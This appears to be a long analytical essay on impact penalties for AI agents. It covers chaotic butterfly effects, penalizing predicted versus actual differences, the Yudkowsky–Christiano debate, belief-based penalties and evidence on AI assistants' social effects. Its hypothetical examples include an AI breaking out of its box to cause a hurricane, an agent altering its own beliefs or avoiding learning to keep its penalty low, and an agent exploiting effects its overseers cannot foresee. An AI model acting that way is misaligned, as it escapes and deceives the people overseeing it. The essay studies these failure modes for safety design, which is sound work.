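If a penalty does neither, it risks what Arbital calls permissiveness inside chaotic systems. An AI that is going to move every molecule in the atmosphere anyway might as well move them to wherever suits its goals. In the road-death example, running the errand already carries an expected penalty of 79.8, and causing 50 deaths on the way would add only another 9.8.

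It isn't always obvious which changes a penalty should allow. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast on the day of a very close election. It serves apricots instead of biscuits to a capricious voter, who then votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. They think this shouldn't count as high impact, because all sorts of minor events could have swung such a close election. Filan is less sure, because an AI that is free to settle many close calls could have an undesirable amount of influence over important features of the world, even if any one of them could have gone either way without it.

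Both views are reasonable because they are about different things. Armstrong and Levinstein are right that a single breakfast or trip for milk is no worse than a gust of wind. Filan worries about an AI that can predict how the voter will react. The wind is as likely to help Alice as Bob, but an AI that can foresee the results of ten thousand breakfasts can choose them all to favor the same side.

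Krakovna has suggested on AXRP that making an agent's behavior easier to understand might help. If an agent serves apricots to someone who wanted biscuits, people can ask why, and they wouldn't expect a cook to answer "so that Charlie would vote a certain way." Krakovna wasn't sure this would work. It seems least likely to work in cases like the milk trip, where the agent could get the result it wanted by leaving two seconds later and nobody would think to ask why.

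### What a designer may leave out

A designer can make an impact penalty ignore which children are born, because the penalty is a tool for making a machine behave well and doesn't have to be true. If a penalty that ignores most of the future does this best, the designer should use it. Consequentialists can't leave those children out of their theory for convenience, because if the children's lives matter, a theory that omits them is false.

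The designer must also choose a baseline, a way to measure distance from it, and a way to describe the world. Krakovna and colleagues note that one can make the first two choices independently. For the third, Armstrong and Levinstein proposed describing the world by millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. An AI that seized control of the planet would be bound to disturb some of them. Two worlds that matched on all these quantities would count as the same world, even if different people lived in them.

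This removes people's names from the description, but their effects remain. For example, a stock exchange with different traders will close on different numbers. Lindner and colleagues point out more generally that measuring the world more coarsely doesn't make it less sensitive, so small disturbances can still grow until they show up in the coarse features. They add that an advanced AI might change how it describes the world in order to predict better, and the designer would then no longer control how coarse the description was.

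Krakovna's rule of thumb on AXRP was that the description should be as coarse as possible while still capturing every difference that people care about. If someone prefers green vases to red ones, it has to include color, but not the positions of the molecules. This rule gives an awkward answer for births. Most people don't care which of two unknown strangers exists in 2150, so the description can leave that out. But they care very much whether a machine replaces their own daughter with somebody else's, so it has to distinguish those two worlds. The cases differ partly in who is already alive. A designer could build that distinction into the description, but future people would then have less protection.

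Measuring what the agent *could* do instead of what happens avoids some of these difficulties. In the 2019 discussion, Krakovna argued that nobody can keep the world's state reversible if every action leads to a different future, but that an agent can still preserve options. For example, if one of the goals in the measure is to have vases, breaking a vase makes that goal harder to achieve in every possible future, whoever else is alive. A goal such as "get a patient to the hospital" works the same way. Delaying a driver by three seconds has little effect on either goal, so Krakovna expected chaotic effects not to be a problem if the designer chooses the goals well.

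However, *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that the attainable utility and future-task methods protect the agent's own options. A hurricane that ruins a distant country might leave a cooling system able to do nearly everything it could before. To make the measure count this harm, the designer has to include goals that stand in for what the people in that country need, which is another way of putting human values into the measure.

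Filan suspected that a designer who had managed all this could teach the machine human values and do without the penalty, though Filan called this more of an impression than a belief. Krakovna replied that a penalty can draw on human values as long as it is easier to build than a full account of them. Krakovna's example was a method that infers what to leave alone from the initial state of the agent's surroundings, with no other human input. This is a fair reply for vases, because their owners have put them where they want them. It is less convincing for births, because the present state of the world doesn't indicate which future children anyone would prefer.

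Ripples give another reason to doubt that a measure can be both useful and independent of human values. A measure that includes them stops useful work, and one that leaves them out relies on somebody's judgment about which changes are unimportant. An AI that could predict the excluded effects might also cause them deliberately, which a driver can't do with the later effects of a trip. Krakovna told AXRP that penalizing butterfly effects and not penalizing them are both problematic.

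The designer is free to choose only what goes into the penalty. Switching the machine on will also change who is born, and when deciding whether to switch it on, the designer is no more entitled than the driver to treat those people as if they don't count.

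## Penalizing predicted instead of actual differences

Greaves can set aside the ripples of helping an old lady across the road because each seems as likely to follow from helping as from not helping. This symmetry didn't remove the ripples from the penalty on the careful and reckless errands, because that penalty measured the distance between two complete futures and only then averaged over the ripples that might occur. A designer can reverse these steps by having the machine first estimate how likely each outcome is if it acts and if it does nothing, then basing the penalty on the difference between the two estimates.

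Suppose the machine assigns a one in a million chance to a murderous dictator arising in the 22nd century, whether or not it runs its errand. Because the two estimates are equal, the errand incurs no penalty for the dictator, even though it may well determine whether the dictator arises. Greaves's reply therefore also applies to a penalty on predicted differences. The penalty still can't be negative, so gains don't offset losses, but no offsetting is needed when the estimates are equal.

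### Estimating first and comparing afterwards

With *W* for the world that results and *P* for the machine's probabilities, the two kinds of penalty are

$$E\big[d(W_{\text{act}}, W_{\text{baseline}})\big] \qquad \text{against} \qquad d(P_{\text{act}}, P_{\text{baseline}})$$

Suppose a hurricane is going to hit one of 1,000 towns, and a machine's errand will disturb the air enough to send the hurricane to a different town. The machine cannot predict which towns are involved. Each town has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being hit with or without the errand, so the predicted difference is zero. But the errand is certain to spare one town and ruin another, so the actual difference is two towns.

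*The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012), a forum post by Stuart Armstrong, contains one of the earliest proposals for an impact penalty. In the proposal, the AI should estimate the probability of each kind of world with and without its intervention, then take the difference between the two probabilities. Armstrong wrote that estimating the difference directly "has problem with chaos", because an AI that expects to move a hurricane knows the difference is large even if it has no idea where the hurricane will go.

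Some later formulas still measure the distance between individual outcomes first and average afterwards. Arbital describes the problem of permissiveness in chaotic systems for a penalty proportional to the expected distance between outcomes. *Low impact agency* cites Greaves on cluelessness and argues that a penalty should count only predictable effects, but its first example formula takes the average distance between the features of two worlds, which also counts unpredictable effects.

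Penalizing predicted differences also lets a designer include everyone who might exist in the description of the world, whereas a designer who penalizes actual differences has to decide whether the description should include who is alive. As far as the machine can tell, delaying a couple by three seconds doesn't change the tiny chance that any particular child they might conceive next month will exist. But endangering a daughter they already have noticeably lowers her chance of being alive next year, so the penalty protects her without a special rule about existing people.

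### The argument between Yudkowsky and Christiano

Armstrong imagined a "master" AI whose only task is to write the source code for a "disciple" AI that will make up to a thousand paperclips. The code travels down a wire, where a random event has a small chance of erasing it. The baseline is the world in which the code is lost. No complete description of a world fits both cases, since only one of them contains the disciple, so Armstrong grouped similar worlds and added up the differences in each group's probability between the two cases, which gives twice the probability shift.

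In the comments, Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that he expected an AI with this penalty to deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale, to cancel out butterfly effects and force the world back towards the baseline. Paul Christiano, whom Armstrong had thanked for help with the post, replied that the AI can always do nothing, so if the task is worth at most 1 unit of reward, it will never accept a penalty above 1. The designer only needs a measure that gives taking over the world a penalty above 1 and some useful act a penalty below 1.

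Yudkowsky doubted that any useful act could incur so small a penalty, because even the currents in the AI's own circuits disturb their surroundings, and the disturbance keeps growing. The AI would avoid the resulting huge penalty by always choosing whatever counted as doing nothing. It would then pursue its other goals through details that the definition of "nothing" left open, such as the exact timing of its display.

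Christiano answered that the penalty depends on the AI's current beliefs. Moving electrons around may have large effects, but the AI's probability for any particular event will be nearly the same however the electrons move.

Yudkowsky asked for something more concrete and gave an example. You ask an AI whether a certain computer program will ever halt. It answers yes, seeing the answer makes you sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI realizes this, breaks out of its box and destroys Florida in the most hurricane-like way it can. Christiano replied that the sneeze may be causally connected to the hurricane without changing its probability, because many other random events matter just as much.

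A commenter, wedrifid, thought this was plainly false. In the example, physics leads to a hurricane if you don't sneeze and to none if you do, and the "background probability" only reflects people's ignorance. Wedrifid was right about what would have happened, which is what matters for whether an act is objectively better. But the penalty Christiano was defending depends on what the AI expects, so it is supposed to reflect ignorance. Florida is in danger only if the AI can work out that this sneeze would prevent that hurricane.

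### A hurricane that depends on many events

Christiano suggested thinking of the hurricane as depending on the parity of a million events, so that it strikes if an odd number of them happen. The outcome is then as sensitive as possible to small disturbances, because changing any one event, such as the sneeze, always changes whether the hurricane strikes.

Take the sneeze and 100 other events, and suppose that the agent has a best guess about each of the 100, with an independent chance *c* of being right. Once it knows whether you will sneeze, its forecast is correct if it has made an even number of mistakes, because mistakes cancel in pairs, and wrong if it has made an odd number. Preventing the sneeze reverses the forecast. The agent's probability for the hurricane therefore changes by

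$$P(\text{even number of mistakes}) - P(\text{odd number of mistakes}) = (2c-1)^{100}$$

| Confidence about each event | Expected mistakes | Hurricane's probability, depending on the sneeze | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 50% or 50% | 0 |
| 90% | 10 | 50% or 50%, almost exactly | 2 × 10<sup>−10</sup> |
| 99% | 1 | 43% or 57% | 0.13 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 9% or 91% | 0.82 |

An agent that is 90% sure of every event knows a great deal about the weather, but preventing the sneeze changes its probability for the hurricane by two parts in ten billion. If the agent is 99.9% sure of every event, the same act moves that probability between about 9% and 91%. The agent could then use sneezes to influence whether hurricanes occur, and a penalty on predicted differences would count each hurricane nearly in full.

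The protection therefore depends on how little the agent can predict. It fails once the agent expects to make fewer than about one mistake in total, and the more events there are, the harder it is to predict them that well. With a million events, the sneeze would move the hurricane's probability from 25% to 75% only if the agent were wrong about just one event in three million. If there is even one event about which the agent knows nothing, the change in probability is exactly zero. Wedrifid pointed out that the change is never quite zero if the agent knows something about every event, but Christiano thought it pedantic to distinguish 2<sup>−billion</sup> from zero.

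Filan asked on AXRP what separates aimed hurricanes from accidental ones, and the parity model suggests an answer that doesn't mention what people care about. Unlike an agent that changes the weather by accident, an agent that steers a hurricane has to know enough to change its own probability for where the storm will land.

Real chaotic systems also limit how quickly an agent can acquire such knowledge. If small errors in a forecast double every day, forecasting ten days further ahead requires measurements about a thousand times as precise. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, uses chaos to dismiss stories in which an AI in a box subtly alters someone's tone of voice, starting a long chain of events that ends with nanofactories killing everyone. That seems right about long chains, but a capable agent could look for shorter ones, or for chains that pass through something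 more predictable than the weather.

### The two errands again

The ripples in the road-death example had a standard deviation of 100. Suppose now that the number of deaths in each future varies independently around its average, with a standard deviation *s* of 70.7. The difference between two such futures has a standard deviation of 70.7 × √2 = 100, so the ripples are as large as before. If an act moves the average by *μ*, the probability shift is

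$$\text{shift} = 2\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{2s}\right) - 1$$

| Act | Foreseeable change | Expected actual difference | Probability shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful errand | 1 | 79.8 | 0.006 |
| Reckless errand | 50 | 89.6 | 0.28 |

The penalty for the reckless errand is now about 49 times the penalty for the careful one, where before it was 12% larger. If the careful errand earns 10 points and the reckless one 12, the machine chooses the careful errand for any weight on the penalty between about 7.4 and 1,770. No weight on the actual difference had that effect. The designer doesn't need to know the size of the ripples very accurately. If they were ten times as large, the range would be about 72 to 17,700, and a weight of 500 would still work.

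This also removes most of the incentive to do harm that chaotic effects would otherwise mask, because nearly the whole penalty for the reckless errand now comes from the 50 deaths.

But the shift can never exceed 1, so a machine that expects to kill a million people is penalized no more than a machine that expects to kill a thousand. Armstrong and Levinstein write that their penalty has no upper bound, but the main formula they propose is a difference between two probabilities, which can't exceed 1 either. Christiano's first reply to Yudkowsky gives the remedy. If the task can earn at most 12 points, giving the shift any weight above 12 makes doing nothing better than an act with a shift of 1. This is why Armstrong and Levinstein also require a limit on the reward for the task.

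Their formula differs from the probability shift in another way that matters. It takes the largest change in the probability of any one combination of values for their millions or billions of variables:

$$R = \max_{w}\,\big|P(V_w \mid \text{on}) - P(V_w \mid \text{off})\big|$$

When there are very many combinations, each has a tiny probability, so the largest change is tiny too. In the road example, no exact number of deaths has a probability above about 0.6% if the machine does nothing. A machine that was sure to cause thousands of extra deaths, but couldn't predict exactly how many, would have a penalty of about 0.006. Armstrong and Levinstein allow that "softer" versions of the maximum might work as well. Adding up the changes, as in Armstrong's 2012 post, does much better here.

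Even the sum is seriously defective, because it measures how much probability moves but not where it goes. An errand with a 0.56% chance of causing human extinction, and no other foreseeable effect, would have the same shift as the careful errand, which saves a life. A designer could instead compare the *expected number* of deaths with and without the errand. That difference is 1 for the careful errand, 50 for the reckless one and about 45 million for the one that risks extinction. But it is zero for a gamble that is equally likely to cause 1,000 extra deaths or prevent 1,000, even though the gamble's shift is nearly 1. Penalizing both the shift and the difference in expected deaths would be safer.

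### Large effects that an agent can foresee

Wedrifid's second example doesn't depend on the weather. The AI again has to say whether a certain program will halt, but this time the answer amounts to proving a theorem. The AI can predict that the theorem will lead to a new understanding of some applied physics and then to a new way of producing energy, after which society will develop in one of a few ways, all far from the baseline. Refusing to answer might be even worse, because it would show people how important the answer was.

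Yudkowsky congratulated wedrifid and said that a single predictable butterfly effect was enough to defeat the proposal. In the example Yudkowsky would have used, the AI foresees that its answer will cause a researcher to break up with a partner, and then goes to extreme lengths to reunite them.

Christiano responded by narrowing the proposal so that the penalty covered only the next hour. During that hour the designers would destroy everything in the box except the answer, which they would read afterward. Yudkowsky asked whether this differed from building an AI that cares only about the next hour, limiting its output and blowing up the computer. None of the safety seemed to come from measuring impact. Christiano largely agreed, calling the scheme a formal version of "stay in the box", and said the argument was only meant to show that butterfly effects were not the obstacle. Christiano seems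 to have been right about that, but Yudkowsky and wedrifid were right that a trivial act can have large effects that a clever agent would foresee.

In Armstrong and Levinstein's example of this kind, an AI serves a voter apricots for breakfast, which wins Alice a close election. They describe the voter as "capricious and unpredictable", and use the example to introduce an approach based on what can be predicted in advance. If the AI can't tell how apricots will affect the vote, serving them doesn't change the probability it assigns to Alice winning, so the breakfast has no impact under this approach.

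Ignorance reduces the predicted difference less in an election than in the parity model. Suppose there are 100 other voters and the AI has no idea how any of them will vote. If it can determine the last vote, it changes Alice's chance of winning by the chance that the others split evenly, which is about 8 percentage points. In the parity model, the AI was equally ignorant about the 100 other events, and the sneeze did not change the hurricane's probability. This is because a sneeze is as likely to cause a hurricane as to prevent one, whereas an extra vote for Alice can only help her.

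If the AI also knows that the others will split evenly, its choice of breakfast changes Alice's chance of winning from 0 to 100%, and the penalty is at its maximum. Armstrong and Levinstein call the breakfast low impact because many minor events could have swung the election. That is still true when the AI can foresee the result, so by their argument the breakfast should still count as low impact, despite the maximum penalty. The penalty seems more sensible here, because this is the kind of influence that worried Filan.

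Even with the penalty, such an AI still takes the election into account. In Filan's version of the case, the voter would have eaten apricots without the AI but would prefer biscuits. Most impact penalties lead the AI to serve apricots, so that the election goes the way it would have gone without the AI. Here the voter only gets a less enjoyable breakfast, but an AI that foresaw more could have similar reasons to interfere with almost anything people do.

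People's reactions to the AI are also fairly predictable, so Armstrong and Levinstein would put it in a sealed box, more to stop anyone from noticing whether it was on than to confine it. Because the penalty covers foreseen benefits as well as harms, they also look for deliberate loopholes that would let the AI do the good its designers want.

### Whose beliefs should count

In the 2019 discussion *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, Krakovna suggested measuring impact with a weak model of the world that, like a human's, doesn't capture butterfly effects. But it matters a good deal whose predictions the penalty uses because, as Krakovna also saw, an able agent could foresee effects that its overseers can't. If the penalty left those effects out, the agent could use them to get what it wanted.

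The agent's own beliefs are the natural choice, because an agent can only aim at effects it can foresee. Armstrong and Levinstein note that an AI's limited ability to predict helps to separate its small, inadvertent effects from the large, deliberate ones they want to prevent. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses a penalty of this type, called Belief-AUP, which adapts the attainable utility measure to an assistant that can't observe everything. Given a list of *k* features of the world, each scored from 0 to 1, the penalty is

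$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big|E_{b}[u_i] - E_{b'}[u_i]\Big|$$

where *b* is what the assistant believes now and *b′* is what it believes after acting. One of the features might be whether the off switch works. If the assistant is 95% sure that it works now and would be only 60% sure after some act, that feature contributes 0.35 before the average. The formula averages over the assistant's uncertainty before it takes the distance, so symmetric ripples add nothing. It does assume that the world would stay as it is if the assistant did nothing. That may be acceptable over a single step, but over longer periods it would bring back the robot that takes the sushi off the belt.

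If the penalty depends on the agent's beliefs, the agent has a reason to control what it believes. *Low impact agency* warns that an agent could alter its own model of the world until it "believes" that its impact is low, and in 2023 found hardly any research on the problem. Less drastically, an agent could avoid learning about its effects. An AI that would have to avoid biscuits if it knew how the voter would react has a reason not to find out. An agent that does keep learning will foresee more of its effects and may then incur such a large penalty that it does nothing, as Lindner and colleagues argued about better prediction in general.

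A designer might try to avoid all this by using the beliefs of an ideal reasoner. Armstrong and Levinstein consider a proposal like this, based on the idea that an undetectable effect is a small one. If no trace remains of someone who lived in 19th-century London, that person probably had very little impact. Let *P* be the ideal reasoner's probability for some later event *g*, and let *E′* be the AI's own expectation of what that reasoner would conclude. The penalty is

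$$R = E'\Big(\big|P(g \mid \text{on}) - P(g \mid \text{off})\big|\Big)$$

This measure again computes distances first and then averages them. If the ideal reasoner could trace the AI's influence through the weather, the AI would expect a large difference without knowing its direction, and these effects would again add to the penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that an ideal reasoner with enough data might always detect the AI. They suggest instead measuring how large a random sample of the future the reasoner would need to tell that the AI had been on.

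The penalty could also be based on the overseers' beliefs. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) bases a penalty on how several overseers score an act relative to a cautious alternative, so the penalty doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs. This makes it harder for the agent to lower its penalty by deceiving itself, but effects that only the agent can foresee may go uncounted. A designer could compute one penalty from the agent's beliefs and another from the overseers', then apply the larger. That would cover hurricanes the agent caused on purpose, as long as it reported its beliefs honestly, but it would also combine the reasons for doing nothing that each penalty gives the agent.

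### What current systems can predict

AI agents built on language models already use predictions to avoid harm, though usually by checking them against written rules instead of measuring a distance from a baseline. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SafePred*, describe an agent that gets a project running by changing the whole computer's version of the programming language Python. The change works at once but breaks other programs that relied on the old version. In their system, a separate model predicts the immediate and later consequences of each proposed action and sends risky actions back for revision. They report safety scores above 97.6% on two sets of tests. They avoid simulating many steps ahead, which they consider unreliable.

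Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, found good reason for that caution. They asked seven models to predict whether actions up to six steps ahead would break safety rules. Several models caught a much smaller share of the risky actions after the first step. Their overall accuracy often held up because most actions were safe, and a model could be right about those while missing the dangerous ones.

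An agent that forecasts poorly predicts little difference between the distant future with its act and without it, so it incurs little penalty for distant effects. This is appropriate for a change in who is born, but not for the broken Python installation, which a more careful forecaster would have expected. A penalty on predicted differences is the same in both cases, because the agent's probabilities are equal whether nobody could have predicted the effect or the agent merely failed to.

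Errors also matter more when an agent chooses among many plans. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, warns that optimization can favor the actions whose outcomes a model predicts too optimistically. Suppose an agent considers 1,000 plans that all have a true shift of 0.1, and its estimates are typically off by 0.02. The lowest estimate will be about 0.035, and an agent trying to avoid the penalty will pick that plan.

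Zhao and colleagues also tested whether agents were safer because the predictions were accurate. With one model, Qwen3.5-27B, a guard that blocked actions based on predictions raised the safety score from 76.8 to 85.1 out of 100. When the experimenters inverted the predictions, the safety score rose further, to 90.1, but the task-completion score fell from 82.4 to 13.7. An agent that gets almost nothing done has few chances to break a rule, so a high safety score is weak evidence that a penalty separates harmful acts from harmless ones.

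In software, one can sometimes observe the actual difference instead of predicting it. *The Helpful Agent Problem* also tests an automatic check that reports errors caused by an agent's earlier favors. One version identified the exact code responsible by working out what would have happened without it. The results suggest that such feedback can help agents choose safer ways of doing favors without refusing them. These comparisons are feasible because one can run the same tests on the same program twice, which is impossible with a city.

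*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures side effects without comparing worlds. Its benchmark covers email, calendar and support-ticket tasks, and it counts any change to the records that the user hasn't authorized as a side effect, whether or not it does harm. Of 2,211 runs with 11 models, 15.2% included at least one such change, as did 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. The rate was 38.8% on ambiguous requests, such as a request to forward an email when two messages fit the description and the agent should have asked which one the user meant.

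This standard doesn't count the ripple effects of an authorized action as side effects. For example, sending an email may change when its recipient leaves the office, and so which children are born. But an agent that could predict those effects could influence them by choosing when to send the email, and if the user hadn't specified a time, the benchmark would record nothing wrong.

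## Penalties when effects are systematic but poorly understood

An AI assistant that sends an email has no reason to expect the recipient's future children to be better or worse people than the children the recipient would otherwise have had. But it has some reason to expect that people who leave their email to an assistant will talk to each other less, and some reason to expect that they will talk more, because they will have more time for their friends. Many effects of AI systems on habits, employment and politics are systematic in this way, but nobody understands them well enough to be confident of their direction.

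These effects have the same structure as the effect of bednets on population, which Greaves used to illustrate complex cluelessness. Research on impact penalties doesn't seem to discuss this similarity. *Low impact agency* cites Greaves, but only about chaotic effects such as a delayed conception. The implications of complex cluelessness for penalties therefore have to be inferred.

### Two weeks without ChatGPT

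Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Most of them used ChatGPT mainly for tasks rather than for company. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and met more people in person. Two weeks after the trial ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

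Before the trial, it was plausible that an assistant would save people time that they then spent with friends, but also that it might replace the people they would otherwise have asked for help. The results favor the second effect, and some participants said they had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead of using an assistant.

The evidence isn't strong. The researchers recruited enough people to detect an effect of 0.3, three times the one they found. In the one-day group, 26% of participants dropped out, compared with 14% in the two-week group. The researchers found no significant change in participants' mood or general well-being. The trial also couldn't show what would happen if everyone gave up AI at once, because participants' friends and colleagues could keep using it.

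People with older accounts benefited more from stopping their use of AI, but the effect on loneliness did not depend on how much time they had spent with it each day. One explanation is that the assistant had become part of their routine. If so, the loneliness comes from a habit, and it makes little sense to ask how much of it any one conversation caused.

### How a million runs turn noise into a tendency

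Even when each run does contribute a definite amount, the amount may be far too small to notice. Suppose each run of a system raises some quantity by 0.1 on average, with a random error of 100 in either direction. After *n* independent runs, the total bias and the typical random error are

$$0.1\,n \qquad \text{and} \qquad 100\sqrt{n}$$

and these are equal when *n* is one million.

| Runs | Total bias | Typical random error | Chance that the quantity has risen |
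|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 100 | 50.04% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 54% |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 84% |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 | almost 100% |

Burch-Brown used similar reasoning to recommend patterns of action even when the result of each action is unpredictable. By the same reasoning, an AI system can be almost certain to change something over many runs even though no single run changes it noticeably.

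A million runs is not many. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports that ChatGPT had more than 100 million users within two months of its release. At one conversation per user per day, they would start a million conversations in under 15 minutes.

A penalty applied to each run separately barely reflects the bias. Suppose the designer penalizes the expected size of the actual change after each run. The random error alone gives a penalty of 79.8, and the bias raises it by 0.00004. Over a million runs, the bias adds about 40 to a total penalty of about 80 million. If the designer instead compared the whole deployment with a world without it, the expected size of the difference would be about 117,000 with the bias and 80,000 without the bias, and the gap between these figures would widen with each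 further run.

Penalizing predicted differences would work better if the agent knew about the bias, since a million penalties of 0.1 add up to the right total. But distinguishing a bias of 0.1 from zero with the usual confidence would take about four million runs. Until then, an honest agent with no other evidence will estimate the bias at zero. And if the designer has told it to ignore changes smaller than 1, it will incur no penalty on any run, even after it has learned about the bias.

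The example also assumes that the errors on different runs are independent, which is doubtful for copies of the same model. If the errors on any two runs had a correlation of one millionth, the total random error would eventually grow as fast as the bias and stay about the same size as it. An error that all the copies share is a systematic effect whose direction nobody knows beforehand.

Something like this happened to the word "delve". For about 18 months, most chatbot users were using GPT-3.5, which produced the word unusually often. Yakura and colleagues analyzed 824,634 podcast episodes of unscripted speech and compared how often each word was used with a mix of other words that had followed the same course before ChatGPT came out. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44% above the expected level. It then fell to 15% below, around the time that a new free model appeared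 and people began to recognize the word as a sign of AI writing. Anyone who had extrapolated from the first 18 months would have got the direction wrong. So scale makes some tendency very likely, but a designer can't infer from scale which way the tendency will go or how long it will last.

### Three rules for a range of predictions

Suppose a town is deciding whether to give its residents an AI assistant, and wants to protect the time they spend together, measured in thousands of hours a week. The assistant will foreseeably add 1 by helping people arrange to meet. It will also either free up time, adding 100, or displace contact, removing 100. If the evidence allows any probability from 0.3 to 0.7 for the good effect, the expected change ranges from −39 to 41, as it did for the donation to charity. A designer could turn this range into a penalty in at least three ways:

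| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Penalize the largest change that any of the probabilities predicts | 41 |
| Penalize only the change that all of the probabilities agree on | 0 |
| Bracket the effect whose direction is unclear and penalize the rest | 1 |

Penalizing the largest change errs on the side of caution. *Low impact agency* similarly recommends that, when people disagree about impact, an act should count as impactful if anybody would count it so. But if launching the assistant earns 10 points and the penalty has a weight of 1, the assistant stays off. Almost any widely used system would stay off too, because there is nearly always some reasonable assignment of probabilities under which it greatly changes something important.

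The figure of 41 also comes from the optimistic end of the range, because the penalty treats gains and losses alike. A designer who worried only about losses would use 39. If the town already has the assistant and treats its presence as the baseline, taking it away incurs the same penalty, so the rule favors the status quo.

If the designer penalizes only the amount of change that every probability implies, the penalty is 0, because the expected change is positive under some probabilities and negative under others. This rule never stops a useful system because of an arbitrary number, and it responds to clear evidence. If trials narrowed the probability of the good effect to between 0.3 and 0.4, the expected change would range from −39 to −19, and the penalty would rise to 19. But until there is such evidence, the rule permits nearly everything. It would give no penalty to a system whose expected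 change ranged from −1,000,000 to 1.

Penalizing only the change that all the probabilities agree on also discourages research. Evidence that narrows the range can raise that change but never lower it, so a company keeps its penalty lowest by not looking for evidence. Penalizing the largest change encourages research, because narrowing the range can only reduce the penalty or leave it the same.

Bracketing counts only the foreseen change of 1. It appeals here for the same reason as it does for donors, because deciding by what one can tell seems like common sense. The penalty also stays at 1 however wide the range of probabilities is, whereas raising the highest probability from 0.7 to 0.8 would increase the largest change from 41 to 61. But this rule penalizes the one effect that everybody expects to be good and ignores one whose expected size could be forty times as large.

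Kollin and colleagues point out that people can be more clueless about an earlier effect than a later one, so a designer can't get the same result by ignoring everything after a certain date. For example, an assistant's effect on loneliness might appear within weeks and still be harder to predict than how much electricity it will use next year.

Bracketing can also go wrong when different people apply it to different parts of a decision. In a case adapted from Kollin and colleagues, two systems affect four people, and nobody has any idea whether some event will happen:

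| System | Ann, Ben, Cat and Dan, if it happens | Ann, Ben, Cat and Dan, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 10, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 10, 1 |
| Second | 0, 0, 20, 0 | 0, 20, 0, 0 |

An office responsible for Ann and Ben can't tell which system is better for Ben, so it ignores the effects on him and picks the first system for Ann's sake. An office responsible for Cat and Dan picks the first system for Dan's sake. Yet the first system is certain to produce a total of 12, and the second a total of 20.

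A designer might do better to keep the cautious rule and change what a high penalty does. Lindner and colleagues suggest treating it as a sign that the designer should give feedback, instead of deducting it directly from the reward. A penalty of 41 would then prompt a question to the designer. Under complex cluelessness the designer won't know the answer either, but could give the assistant to a few randomly chosen neighborhoods and see what happens before offering it to the rest.

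### Whether a measure can be neutral about values

Someone has to choose the quantities for all of these rules. Time spent together is an obvious choice only to someone who already knows that people value company. That fits Krakovna's view that a useful measure probably can't be neutral about values, a point Krakovna credited on AXRP to another researcher, Rohin Shah.

Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each tonne of waste. If one process releases ten tonnes of oxygen and another, equally productive, releases two tonnes of poison, the AI will choose the poison. Adjusting the penalty's weight doesn't help, because the AI will shut down the plant if the weight is high and still choose the poison if it is lower.

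Describing the world in terms of large objects doesn't avoid the problem. In an example that *Low impact agency* takes from Armstrong, an AI realizes that its actions have very slightly unbalanced the Earth, and that this will shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Killing every human would displace a trivial amount of mass in comparison.

The best argument for a neutral measure comes from attainable utility. An act that greatly changes an agent's ability to pursue many different goals will probably also affect what people want, even if nobody has told the agent what that is. This is plausible for a fire or a power cut, but less so for loneliness, because an assistant's abilities may not change when its users see less of each other. Overman and Bayati, who build on this measure, let the designer replace the agent's goals with any scoring functions, so the designer could easily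 bring human values into the measure.

Filan suspects that a designer could skip the penalty and teach the machine human values instead. Filan reasons that the right description of the world must be very close to the one people use to judge how good a world is, so finding it might take as much human input as teaching those values.

Krakovna told AXRP that it wasn't important for a measure to be neutral, and was unsure whether building one would be easier than teaching values in general. But a separate penalty might at least be easier for people to interpret. Krakovna also hoped that a household robot would learn to represent things like vases and their colors as it worked, and that designers could then define the penalty in those terms. That would reduce the human input that worried Filan. Today's language models presumably have some concept of loneliness too, but that concept isn't enough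 to determine how much using a model contributes to loneliness.

### The case for a rough list

Filan's suspicion is most convincing if the measure has to be exact. *Low impact agency* gives several reasons to think a rough list of protected quantities could still be useful. The measure has to be accurate only for acts that change little, since it just has to steer the agent away from the rest. If the designer isn't sure whether something matters, including it prevents some useful work but doesn't make the agent more dangerous. By contrast, a machine that pursues a mistaken account of human values may do something terrible because of the mistake.

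The list can also include things that nobody cares about in themselves. If the moon disappeared, people would mind mostly because of what followed, but a penalty on losing the moon would still protect them. Similarly, hardly anyone cares how often podcasters use the word "delve", but its rise showed that a chatbot was changing how people talk. Tracking "delve" alone would later have suggested that this influence had ended, even though words such as "boast" and "meticulous" stayed above their expected levels after "delve" had fallen.

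*Low impact agency* also argues that people agree more about what is impactful than about what is good. For example, Gandhi and Hitler would both have called the invasion of Poland a major event. This agreement holds for events that everyone recognizes, but people disagree a great deal about whether AI assistants will transform politics. The agreement is therefore more useful for deciding what to put on the list than for predicting how a system will affect the items on it.

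Penalizing even a very short list of harms can help. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, penalizing a single named harm nearly halved it, though it also reduced useful help. But the experimenters had set up that harm themselves and knew exactly where to look, which the designer of a widely used assistant does not. Krakovna's main worry about impact penalties was that a seemingly effective one would give people a false sense of security and lead them to leave out better safeguards.

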